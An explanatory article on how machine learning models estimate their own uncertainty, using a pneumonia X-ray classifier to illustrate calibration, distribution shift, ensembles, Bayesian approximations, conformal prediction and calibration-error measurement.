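# Uncertainty estimates in machine learning: how they make systems more reliable, and how they fail

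## What makes a learned model reliable, and where does uncertainty come in?

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. In supervised learning, the usual kind for recognition and diagnosis, each example pairs an input with a known answer, called a label. A chest X-ray, for example, might be labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Training adjusts the model until it maps inputs to labels well, and the finished model applies the same mapping to unlabelled X-rays. Many models also give each answer a probability. Engineers use these probabilities as uncertainty estimates, so that the system can act on answers that are likely to be right and send the rest to a doctor, a slower method or a simple fixed rule.

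The X-ray example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used neural networks to detect pneumonia. They used a total of 158,323 chest X-rays for training and testing, from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their classifier is the running example below.

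### Reliability in the engineer's sense

Engineers had a definition of reliability long before anyone applied it to learned models. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), from the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval" under given conditions. The interval can be measured in hours, operating cycles or distance, and the conditions include the mode of operation, the environment and the maintenance. A second entry, Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;* (2015), defines the corresponding measure as the probability of performing as required over the interval.

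Measuring reliability in hours makes little sense for a program that sits idle until somebody sends it an image. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest counting calls to the algorithm instead. A reliability claim for the classifier might then be that it has at least a 95% probability of missing no more than two cases of pneumonia in the next 1,000 frontal chest X-rays from this emergency department. Hong and colleagues also treat the training data as part of the operating environment, since a model may not recognise an object that its training set lacked. The training data therefore limit the conditions of use, even if nobody has written those limits down.

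Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim that a system is reliable is valid only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, which stops being valid once the conditions materially change. All three are easier to supply for an X-ray classifier than for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in many steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the classical definition of reliability does not yet apply to agents, because nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and instructions that an agent will meet.

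Uncertainty comes in through the words "as required", because the requirements can cover what a system does when it is unsure. Pan and colleagues, writing about systems that generate chains of reasoning, count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and abstains or calls in a person. A hospital could likewise require its classifier to answer the clear cases and hand the doubtful ones to a person. It would also have to state how many cases the classifier must answer, since a system that hands over every case makes no mistakes but is useless.

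### Why test accuracy is not yet a reliability claim

Developers usually report average accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. A classifier with 99% accuracy still has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of classifying 100 X-rays without a mistake, assuming its errors are independent. Errors with a common cause, such as a new scanner, occur together.

Accuracy also depends on how common the disease is. Of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays, 39 had a pneumonia label. A program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 99% accurate on these X-rays but miss all 39. A milder form of this problem affects subgroups. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) point out in *Tutorial* that a classifier can have high overall accuracy but do very badly on a kind of patient underrepresented in its training data.

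Two models with equal accuracy can also fail in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks with one that fails on a different set each time. Engineers can put guardrails around the fixed set. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that capability alone guarantees reliability only at 100% accuracy, and that below that point the pattern and severity of failures still matter.

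Test results apply only to data like the test set. Zech and colleagues scored their models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is rough because there were only 39 positive cases, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, 0.745 to 0.885, is well below 0.931. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats performance on data similar to the training data as one of five separate measures. The others are performance on slightly different data, detection of very different data, the quality of the model's confidence and resistance to deliberate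 tampering.

### What a trained model contains

Training produces an estimate of a conditional probability, p(y|x), which is how often the label y goes with the input x in the data. This follows from the usual training penalty, which for each example is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Suppose 100 training X-rays are indistinguishable to the model and 70 of them have the label "pneumonia". If the model gives all of them a pneumonia probability of q, the average penalty is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero shows that this penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, the share of these X-rays labeled "pneumonia".

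That calculation doesn't include the reason 70 of the images have the label. The model can lower its penalty by using a white patch in the lung, which pneumonia causes, or a marker that one hospital's technicians place in the corner of the image, if that hospital treats more pneumonia. The model is given no separate information about which cue comes from the disease and which comes from the hospital.

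### Confidence, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

*Confidence* is the probability that a model assigns to its answer being right. If the classifier puts the probability of pneumonia at 0.2, its answer is "no pneumonia" and its confidence is 0.8.

A model has good *calibration* when its confidence agrees with its results. Perfect calibration means that, for every confidence level c that the model gives,

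P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c.

Of the X-rays that a calibrated classifier answers with 80% confidence, it gets 80% right. Medical researchers often define calibration in terms of the predicted probability of disease instead. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, in which a fraction p of the patients with a predicted probability p must have the disease. For a yes-or-no question, this is stricter than checking confidence in the answer, because a classifier could be overconfident in its "pneumonia" answers and underconfident in its "no pneumonia" answers, and the two errors could cancel when the answers are counted together.

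Calibration matters to a doctor even when the most likely diagnosis is the same. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) compares two eye scans, one with a 0.1% chance of disease and one with a 30% chance. Neither patient is likely to be ill, but the doctor would probably order further tests only for the second. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, though. The program that answers "no pneumonia" to every Indiana X-ray could attach 99% confidence to each answer and be almost perfectly calibrated, even though it would miss every case of pneumonia.

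A model is *overconfident* when its average confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right, as when the classifier averages 95% confidence but gets 85% of its X-rays right. Pedersen and colleagues built a classifier for collapsed lung on MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on medical images and text, and found that it was overconfident even though its AUC was a respectable 0.839. This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

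Low confidence can have different causes. *Aleatoric uncertainty* remains however much data the model has, because the same input can have different outcomes. A hazy patch on a chest X-ray may come from pneumonia or from fluid due to heart failure, and if both produce the same image, training on more X-rays will not help the model tell them apart. Adding a blood test result to the input might. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from limited data or knowledge, and more of either could reduce it. For example, a classifier trained on few X-rays of children would improve with more of them. Either kind of uncertainty can produce a probability of 0.5, so the probability alone doesn't show whether more data would help.

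### When the conditions change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but 1.0% of those from Indiana, so a classifier moved from New York to Indiana would be used on a different mix of patients. The usual performance guarantees assume no such shift, an assumption that often fails in healthcare, as *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes. Engineers can prepare for shifts they foresee, but Rudner and Toner warn that a model whose uncertainty estimates are well calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay well calibrated on meaningfully different data.

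*A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) sorts failures by whether they come from a lack of reliability or a lack of robustness. Reliability, on the engineering definition, concerns the stated conditions, while robustness concerns departures from them. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) describes robustness as the ability to maintain predictive performance under specified changes in the input, such as sensor noise, different lighting or an attacker's deliberate edits.

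Not everyone separates reliability from robustness this way. Saria and Subbaswamy, as well as Rabanser and colleagues, treat robustness as one aspect of reliability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), a paper on aviation safety, attributes both kinds of failure to an inadequate description of the operating conditions and expected inputs. How a failure is classified does depend on the stated conditions. The pneumonia classifier's drop in performance in Indiana is a lack of robustness if its developers promised performance only at Mount Sinai and the NIH, but a failure of reliability if they promised it for any American hospital. The distinction is still useful because a large enough sample from the stated conditions can reveal failures that occur under them, whereas failures under changed conditions are found only if someone tests the change.

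### One source for the answers and the warnings

A *spurious correlation* is an association that predicts the label in the training data but does not hold in all the conditions where the model will be used. In a well-known example, doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain in the image is associated with the diagnosis. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier classifier for collapsed lung that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains but only 0.770 on images without them, which came from patients who had not yet been given a drain.

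In the pneumonia study, the cue was the hospital. The model had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because knowing the hospital there helps a lot in predicting pneumonia. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the other images came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. They also trained a network to identify the source of an image, and it was right on more than 99.9% of those from the two hospitals, so the images contain enough information to tell the hospitals apart. They then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A roughly tenfold difference raised the score on the mixture, but not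 on images from Indiana. They could not rule out effects from other differences between the hospitals in the original data, but this experiment is strong evidence that prevalence played a role.

Such a cue can make a model overconfident at a new hospital. Suppose a shadow is twenty times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in X-rays without. By Bayes' rule, the shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by twenty. This raises the probability from 34.2% to about 91% at Mount Sinai, and from 1.2% to about 20% at the NIH. Both figures are right for their own hospital, and a model that fits the pooled data well will reproduce both. If an Indiana X-ray with the shadow resembles the Mount Sinai images in its markers and texture, the model will give it a 91% probability of pneumonia. The right figure is about 17%, because only 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays show pneumonia.

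The central difficulty with uncertainty estimates in machine learning is that learned associations produce both a model's predictions and the warnings about them, so one flaw can corrupt both. For example, a model may give a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.91, too high to flag the error, because the answer and the confidence come from the same number and a learned association inflated it.

In the calibration plots of Zech and colleagues, a slope of 1 means that the observed rate of pneumonia rises in step with the predicted probability. For a model trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, the slope was 0.047, so a rise of ten percentage points in the predicted probability went with a rise of about half a point in the observed rate. For a model trained at the NIH and tested at Mount Sinai, the slope was 10.4.

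A fallback helps only if something triggers it. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) examines systems in which a small model answers when its confidence is high and otherwise passes the case to a larger one. Corrupted inputs can make the small model less accurate and its confidence less reliable at the same time, so it may answer cases it should have passed to the larger model. If a hospital sent a radiologist only the X-rays with confidence below 0.9, the radiologist would not see the one from Indiana, because the model's confidence was not below that threshold.

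## How does a model estimate its own uncertainty?

In the Indiana example, the confidence of 0.91 came directly from the classifier's output. This kind of estimate is the easiest to get, and most systems already produce it. Other methods use evidence beyond that number, but they usually need more computation or more labelled data.

### Output probabilities and temperature scaling

A neural network for classification computes one number per class, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

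p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. If the logit is 3 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia, the probability of pneumonia is e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.95.

A regression network, which predicts a quantity such as the length of a hospital stay, can output a mean μ and a variance σ² instead of a single number. The usual training penalty is ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), where y is the actual stay. For a group of patients who all get the same prediction, this penalty is lowest when μ is their average stay and σ² is the average squared error around it. The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.

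A classifier's outputs can be positive and add up to 1 without being the probabilities of anything. *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* (Patrone and Kearsley, 2025) examines when a classifier has a probabilistic meaning by varying q, the assumed prevalence of a class such as pneumonia. An ideal classifier labels an image "pneumonia" when q × P(image | pneumonia) exceeds (1 − q) × P(image | no pneumonia), so its label for a given image switches only once as q rises. The value of q at the switch gives the strength of the evidence in the image. For example, an image that switches at q = 1/21 is twenty times as likely to occur in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. If a classifier's labels switch back and forth as q rises, they don't correspond to any such ratio. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so it shows what a meaningful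 probability requires, but not how accurate a real classifier's probabilities are.

In practice, softmax probabilities are often too extreme. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can lower its training penalty further by enlarging all its logits, which pushes its confidence towards 1 without changing a single answer. *Temperature scaling* corrects this by dividing all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature:

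p_k = exp(z_k/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)].

Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest average log penalty on labelled examples kept out of training. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. With T = 2, the 0.95 above becomes 0.82. The classes keep the same order in each case, because the ratio of any two probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j)/T), which is above 1 exactly when z_i is larger than z_j. The model's answers and accuracy therefore don't change.

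Temperature scaling can change the order of cases by confidence when there are more than two classes. Suppose that in case A the top class has one rival, one logit below it, and in case B it has ten rivals, each four logits below. At T = 1 the top probabilities are 0.73 for A and 0.85 for B. At T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.42, so A is now more confident. This change affects selective prediction, in which a model answers its most confident cases first. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python library of uncertainty methods and uses it to compare 23 of them. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, temperature scaling slightly worsened selective prediction. Scaling leaves every answer the same, so the likely reason is a changed order of cases.

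Temperature scaling takes very little computation, but it assumes that one correction suits every input and that the held-out examples resemble the inputs seen in use. A classifier that is overconfident about children and underconfident about adults would need two temperatures. Vector scaling, a more flexible version, gives each class its own multiplier and offset. It can change which class the model predicts, and it did worse than a single temperature on every ImageNet task that Hofman and colleagues ran.

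### Bayesian networks and their approximations

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, the numbers that determine a network's behaviour. Many other sets would fit the training data about as well and give different answers on unusual inputs. A *Bayesian neural network* keeps track of them. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights w before any data, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior p(w|D), the distribution given the training data D. A prediction averages over the posterior:

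p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw.

If the plausible weight settings give similar predictions for an X-ray, the average prediction is about as confident as the individual ones, but if they differ, the average spreads probability more evenly across the possible diagnoses. This assumes that the prior is sensible and that some setting of the weights describes the data well.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so engineers approximate it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reviews the options. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually an independent bell curve for each weight. Training must then find a mean and a spread for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters, and the independence assumption ignores any link between weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo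 instead draws samples of the weights that, in the long run, follow the true posterior. It is more accurate but takes much more computation. Researchers have run it at large scale to obtain a reference posterior, and the approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from it.

*Monte Carlo dropout* is the easiest approximation to add. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal signals to zero at each training step, so that the network does not depend too much on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times and averages the results. Hofman and colleagues used 100 passes and zeroed half of the signals in each. A network that already uses dropout needs no new training, but each answer takes many passes instead of one. The method assumes that the networks produced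 by randomly zeroing signals vary about as much as draws from the posterior would. That is a strong assumption, because the amount of variation depends partly on the dropout rate, which an engineer picks.

The *Laplace approximation* starts from a trained network and measures how steeply the training penalty rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A steeper rise means the data constrain a weight more tightly, so its bell curve of plausible values is narrower. Computing this curvature for all the weights takes a lot of computation, so the most practical versions treat only the last layer as uncertain. They miss any uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers extract, and they describe the posterior around only one solution.

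### Ensembles and the entropy split

A *deep ensemble* is several copies of a network trained on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different data order. Its prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. Ten members need roughly ten times the training of one. In the experiments of Hofman and colleagues, a single network took about 3 hours to train on ImageNet and an ensemble took about 25. Each prediction also requires running every member.

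With several members, it becomes possible to separate two reasons for an uncertain average. The usual tool is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for a fair coin. For M members with predictions p₁, …, p_M and average p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + disagreement.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members usually represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. It is also the *mutual information* between the label and the choice of member, which is how much learning which member to believe reduces uncertainty about the label, on average.

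If both models in a two-model ensemble give an X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.5, their average is also 0.5, and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement, which is the total minus the average of the models' entropies, is 0. The models may have learned that such images are ambiguous. For another X-ray, one model gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average is again 0.5 and the total entropy 1 bit, but each model's entropy is only about 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is about 0.92 bits. In this case the training data have not settled the question, and more examples might.

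Regression has a similar split. By the law of total variance, the variance of the combined prediction equals the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If two members predict stays of 10 and 14 days, each with a variance of 1, the variance of their means is 4 and the total is 5. However, *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that variances summarise only the spread of a prediction and can miss disagreement about its shape. Two members with the same mean and variance would count as agreeing even if one predicted a single peak and the other predicted two.

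### Does disagreement measure epistemic uncertainty?

Researchers agree on the arithmetic of the entropy split but dispute whether the disagreement term should be called "epistemic". Several papers from 2026 argue that it often shouldn't.

*JUCAL* (2026) reports the criticism that mutual information is highest when each member is certain of a different class, whereas total ignorance might look more like members spread evenly over all possible predictions. For two classes, mutual information is 1 bit when members are split evenly between probabilities of 0 and 1, but only about 0.28 bits when they are spread evenly across the range from 0 to 1. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty become nearly useless when labels are ambiguous, and it uses variances instead of entropies.

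In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) raises a deeper objection by proving that the mutual-information measure can contradict the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In the proof, all the training data are of kind A, and each label is set by its own fair coin flip. A single hidden coin toss sets the label of every input of kind B. The right probability for a kind-B input is 0.5, and the measure counts the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic because knowing the result of the hidden toss would reveal the label. No amount of kind-A data reduces that uncertainty, but one labelled example of kind B removes it. X-rays from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set could be in the same position. In that case, an engineer who responded to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data would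 waste money.

Young also shows that ensembles can miss this uncertainty. In a noisy version of the example, the true epistemic term was 0.53 bits, but the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits late, because every network learned the same average prediction. This result applies to networks whose training leads them all to one best predictor. Ordinary ensembles, trained once on a fixed data set, can behave differently. For linear models with more weights than training examples, Young proves that the variance among members is proportional to the square of the scale of their random starting weights. Doubling that scale would therefore quadruple the apparent epistemic uncertainty, even with the same data.

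Small ensembles also have an arithmetical problem, which Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) analyze in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Suppose nine of ten members give pneumonia a probability of 0 and the tenth gives it 0.1. All the doubt comes from one member, which looks like pure disagreement. But the total entropy is 0.081 bits, and the members' average entropy, which is the aleatoric term, is 0.047, more than half of the total. Christensen and colleagues prove that for two classes, no other set of ten predictions with the same total entropy has a lower aleatoric share. So when such an ensemble is very confident, its aleatoric term must exceed its epistemic term, whatever the cause of the remaining doubt. They conjecture that the same pattern holds for more classes.

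Larger networks tend to be more confident, so they reach this limit more often. In experiments with image classifiers of 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest. Adding ensemble members raised that share. Christensen and colleagues also removed three classes from training and tested how well each term identified images of those classes. The aleatoric term often did better than the epistemic term, even though the epistemic term is the one that is supposed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

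The main defence of deep ensembles is *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025). It estimates the mutual information with a bootstrap, which retrains the model many times, each time with new random weights on the training examples. Jain and Bates prove that this estimate approaches the true Bayesian value with enough data. Part of the estimate comes from reweighting the data, and the rest comes from the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data. In their deep learning experiments, the seed accounted for most of the total, and ordinary ensembles, which vary only the seed, captured that part. This would explain why ensembles work well even though nobody designed them as Bayesian samples.

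Jain and Bates assume that the model family contains the true probabilities and that enough data would identify the right parameters. Young's hidden coin cannot be identified from the training data, so their proof does not cover it, and both results can be right. Theory supports using disagreement to estimate uncertainty on inputs like the training data, where more data of the same kind would help. It gives much less support for inputs from elsewhere, which a hospital would most like to catch.

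*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats the entropy terms as imperfect estimators that can still be useful. In its experiments, disagreement worked better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label next, even though it tended to be a worse estimate of how much the model would learn in the long run. Hofman and colleagues found less support for that use. On one data set of synthetic tables, an ensemble averaged 78.3% accuracy when it picked new examples by disagreement and 85.7% when it picked them by total uncertainty. A single network with randomly chosen examples reached 87.5%. On small photographs, the two ensemble strategies tied at 84.3%. It seems safest to use disagreement to rank cases, after checking that the ranking works, and not to treat it as a measure of how much the model doesn't know. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the split between aleatoric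 and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either depending on the model and its inputs.

### Distance from the training data

A more direct way to detect an unfamiliar input is to measure how far it is from the training examples. Comparing raw pixels is a poor way to measure this distance, because shifting an X-ray by a few millimetres changes nearly every pixel. Distance-based methods therefore compare a network's features, the numbers that its last hidden layer computes from the image.

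*Deep deterministic uncertainty* (DDU) fits a multidimensional bell curve to the features of each class in the training set. An input gets a high epistemic score if its features have a low density under all the curves. The entropy of the softmax output serves as the aleatoric score. Two related methods build distance into the classifier. *Deterministic uncertainty quantification* (DUQ) replaces the softmax with the distance to a central point for each class. The *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP) replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain for inputs farther from its training data.

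All three need only one trained network. They assume that inputs that differ in important ways also have different features, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Training a network to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs does not require it to preserve whatever distinguishes a healthy lung from a rare disease absent from the training data, so both may end up with the same features. DDU and SNGP therefore limit how much each layer can stretch or shrink distances, and DUQ adds a training penalty for the same purpose. Even so, distance measures only how unfamiliar an input is. The Indiana X-ray whose markers and texture resembled the Mount Sinai images would lie close to the training data, so its score would not indicate a problem.

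### Split conformal prediction

The methods above produce a number and leave open how far to trust it. *Split conformal prediction* turns the output of any model into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. It needs no retraining, only labelled cases that played no part in training. With 99 such cases and a target coverage of 90%, it works like this:

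1. Choose a score that is high when the model does badly. For a classifier, a common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
2. Compute the score for each of the 99 calibration cases and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, for n cases and a permitted error rate α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
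4. For a new case, compute the score that each possible label would have if it were the true one. The prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An X-ray with a pneumonia probability of 0.2 gets the set {no pneumonia}, and one with 0.45 gets both labels, which means the model is too uncertain to select one. For regression, the score can be the absolute error. If the 90th smallest error is 4 days, the interval for each new patient is the predicted stay plus or minus 4 days. Scores based on predicted quantiles allow wider intervals for harder cases.

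The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The model is fixed before calibration, so the 100 scores, including the new case's score for its true label, are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new score is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when at most 89 calibration scores are smaller than the new score, so its rank is at most 90, which has probability 90/100. If some scores are equal, breaking ties at random keeps all ranks equally likely, and a case with a rank of at most 90 still falls within the threshold, so coverage is at least 90%. The proof doesn't require the model to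 be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated, but a poor model produces large sets.

The 90% is an average over new cases and over possible calibration sets. Long-run coverage varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 99 cases (if the scores have no ties) and less for larger sets. More seriously, the guarantee does not hold for each patient or kind of patient. If 900 of 1,000 X-rays come from adults and 100 from children, coverage of 94% for adults and 54% for children still averages 90%.

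Hofman and colleagues measured this gap on microscope images of mouse bone, using three classes and about fifteen human annotations per image. The annotations can be used to estimate the probability of each label for an image. With the score in step 1, the sets had 90.0% coverage overall, but only 74% of them contained labels that together received at least 90% of the annotators' votes. A score called APS, which adds up probabilities from the most likely label downwards, raised that share to 79% and the average set size from 1.46 labels to 1.82.

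Prediction sets also don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, since an ambiguous image and an unfamiliar one can both produce a large set. Moving the model to a new hospital breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds, although some conformal methods are designed for changing data.

### Which methods hold up

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each paper tends to use its own data and network. Hofman and colleagues ran their methods on the same tasks with the same base architecture, a ResNet-50, and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows part of their ImageNet results. The selective prediction score is the accuracy on the cases that remain after the most uncertain are rejected, averaged over all rejection rates. The other columns give the AUC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. "Near" images show classes similar to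 those in ImageNet, and "far" images come from collections of textures and of wild plants and animals.

| Method | Selective prediction | Near unfamiliar | Far unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
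| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| DDU (distance) | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

Plain softmax is hard to beat at selective prediction. The deep ensemble scored best, but it led by only 0.008 and took about eight times as long to train. The more elaborate methods helped more clearly on images very unlike the training data, where the Laplace approximation did as well as the ensemble with a single network. Dropout used 100 passes per answer but was at most 0.001 better than softmax on any of the three tasks.

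The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. It records the lowest and highest probability that any network assigns to each class, rather than averaging the probabilities. Its measure of epistemic uncertainty is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy possible within those limits. Its better detection scores therefore require no extra training, and they are further evidence that the standard disagreement term misses some of the information in an ensemble.

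Methods that save computation can lose that information. An ensemble whose members share everything except the last layer takes much less computation to train, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, disagreement among its members was no better than chance at detecting unfamiliar images. Evidential networks, which are designed to output both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass, were among the weakest methods on ImageNet.

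The evidence on distance methods is mixed. Gillis and Trappenberg place them in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and Hofman and colleagues recommend DDU as the efficient alternative to an ensemble. DDU matched the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet its AUC for unfamiliar images similar to the training data was 0.681, well below the 0.777 of plain softmax. Such images are the more relevant test for a hospital, where unfamiliar X-rays still resemble the ones used in training, so an engineer would have to try DDU on images from other hospitals before relying on it.

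All these results come from image classifiers of moderate size, and the ranking changed with the task and the data. Language models, which write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, need different signals, such as how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. For a classifier like the one for pneumonia, a deep ensemble remains the best-supported choice if the hospital can afford to train and run it. The hospital can add split conformal prediction to any of these methods, because its guarantee does not depend on which method produces the scores.

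## How do we know whether an uncertainty estimate is good?

A single case cannot show whether a confidence of 0.8 was justified, because even a calibrated model gets one in five such answers wrong. Engineers therefore judge uncertainty estimates on many labelled test cases, and the result depends on the measure they choose.

Suppose two models each pick one of several diagnoses for each of the same 1,000 X-rays, and each model is right on 800. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Model B gives 700 answers a confidence of 0.95 and gets 665 of them right. It gives the other 300 a confidence of 0.45 and gets 135 right. The table compares the two models on the measures this section explains.

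| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.108 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Error rate when answering 70% of cases | 20% | 5% |
| Diagnoses listed per case for at least 90% coverage | 2 | 1.3 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated on these cases, but only Model B helps a radiologist decide which X-rays to check. Its 300 low-confidence cases contain 165 of its 200 errors. A radiologist using Model A would have to pick 300 cases at random and would find about 60 errors.

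### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Real models rarely give two cases exactly the same confidence, so engineers group the cases into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b of the n cases fall in bin b. Model A fills one bin, with an accuracy and a confidence of 0.8. Model B fills two, and the numbers match in both. *Maximum calibration error* is the largest gap in any bin, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, suggests it for uses where an average could hide a dangerous error.

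The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.81 and gets 89 right, and gives another 100 a confidence of 0.89 and gets 81 right. In a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Yet both confidences are off by 0.08, and the model is less accurate on the answers it is more confident about.

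Narrower bins hide less miscalibration, but each holds fewer cases, so chance has more effect. If a calibrated model gives 20 cases a confidence of 0.8, the share it gets right will differ from 0.8 by about 0.07 on average. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions do not cancel. If 200 test cases were split evenly into ten bins like this one, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07. With 2,000 cases in the same ten bins, its ECE would be about 0.02.

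Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, showed the problem by simulating a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a real image classifier. With 200 cases and the usual 15 equal-width bins, the measured ECE was consistently well above its true value of zero. Using bins with equal numbers of cases reduced the bias. The choice of bins also matters when engineers use ECE to pick a recalibration method. In a test on ten image classifiers, choosing by standard ECE led to the same method as choosing by a more careful estimate for only three. The choices matched for seven when ECE was computed with as many equal-count bins as possible without accuracy falling from one bin to the next.

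More data helps slowly. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of test cases, and the bound on the error shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases.

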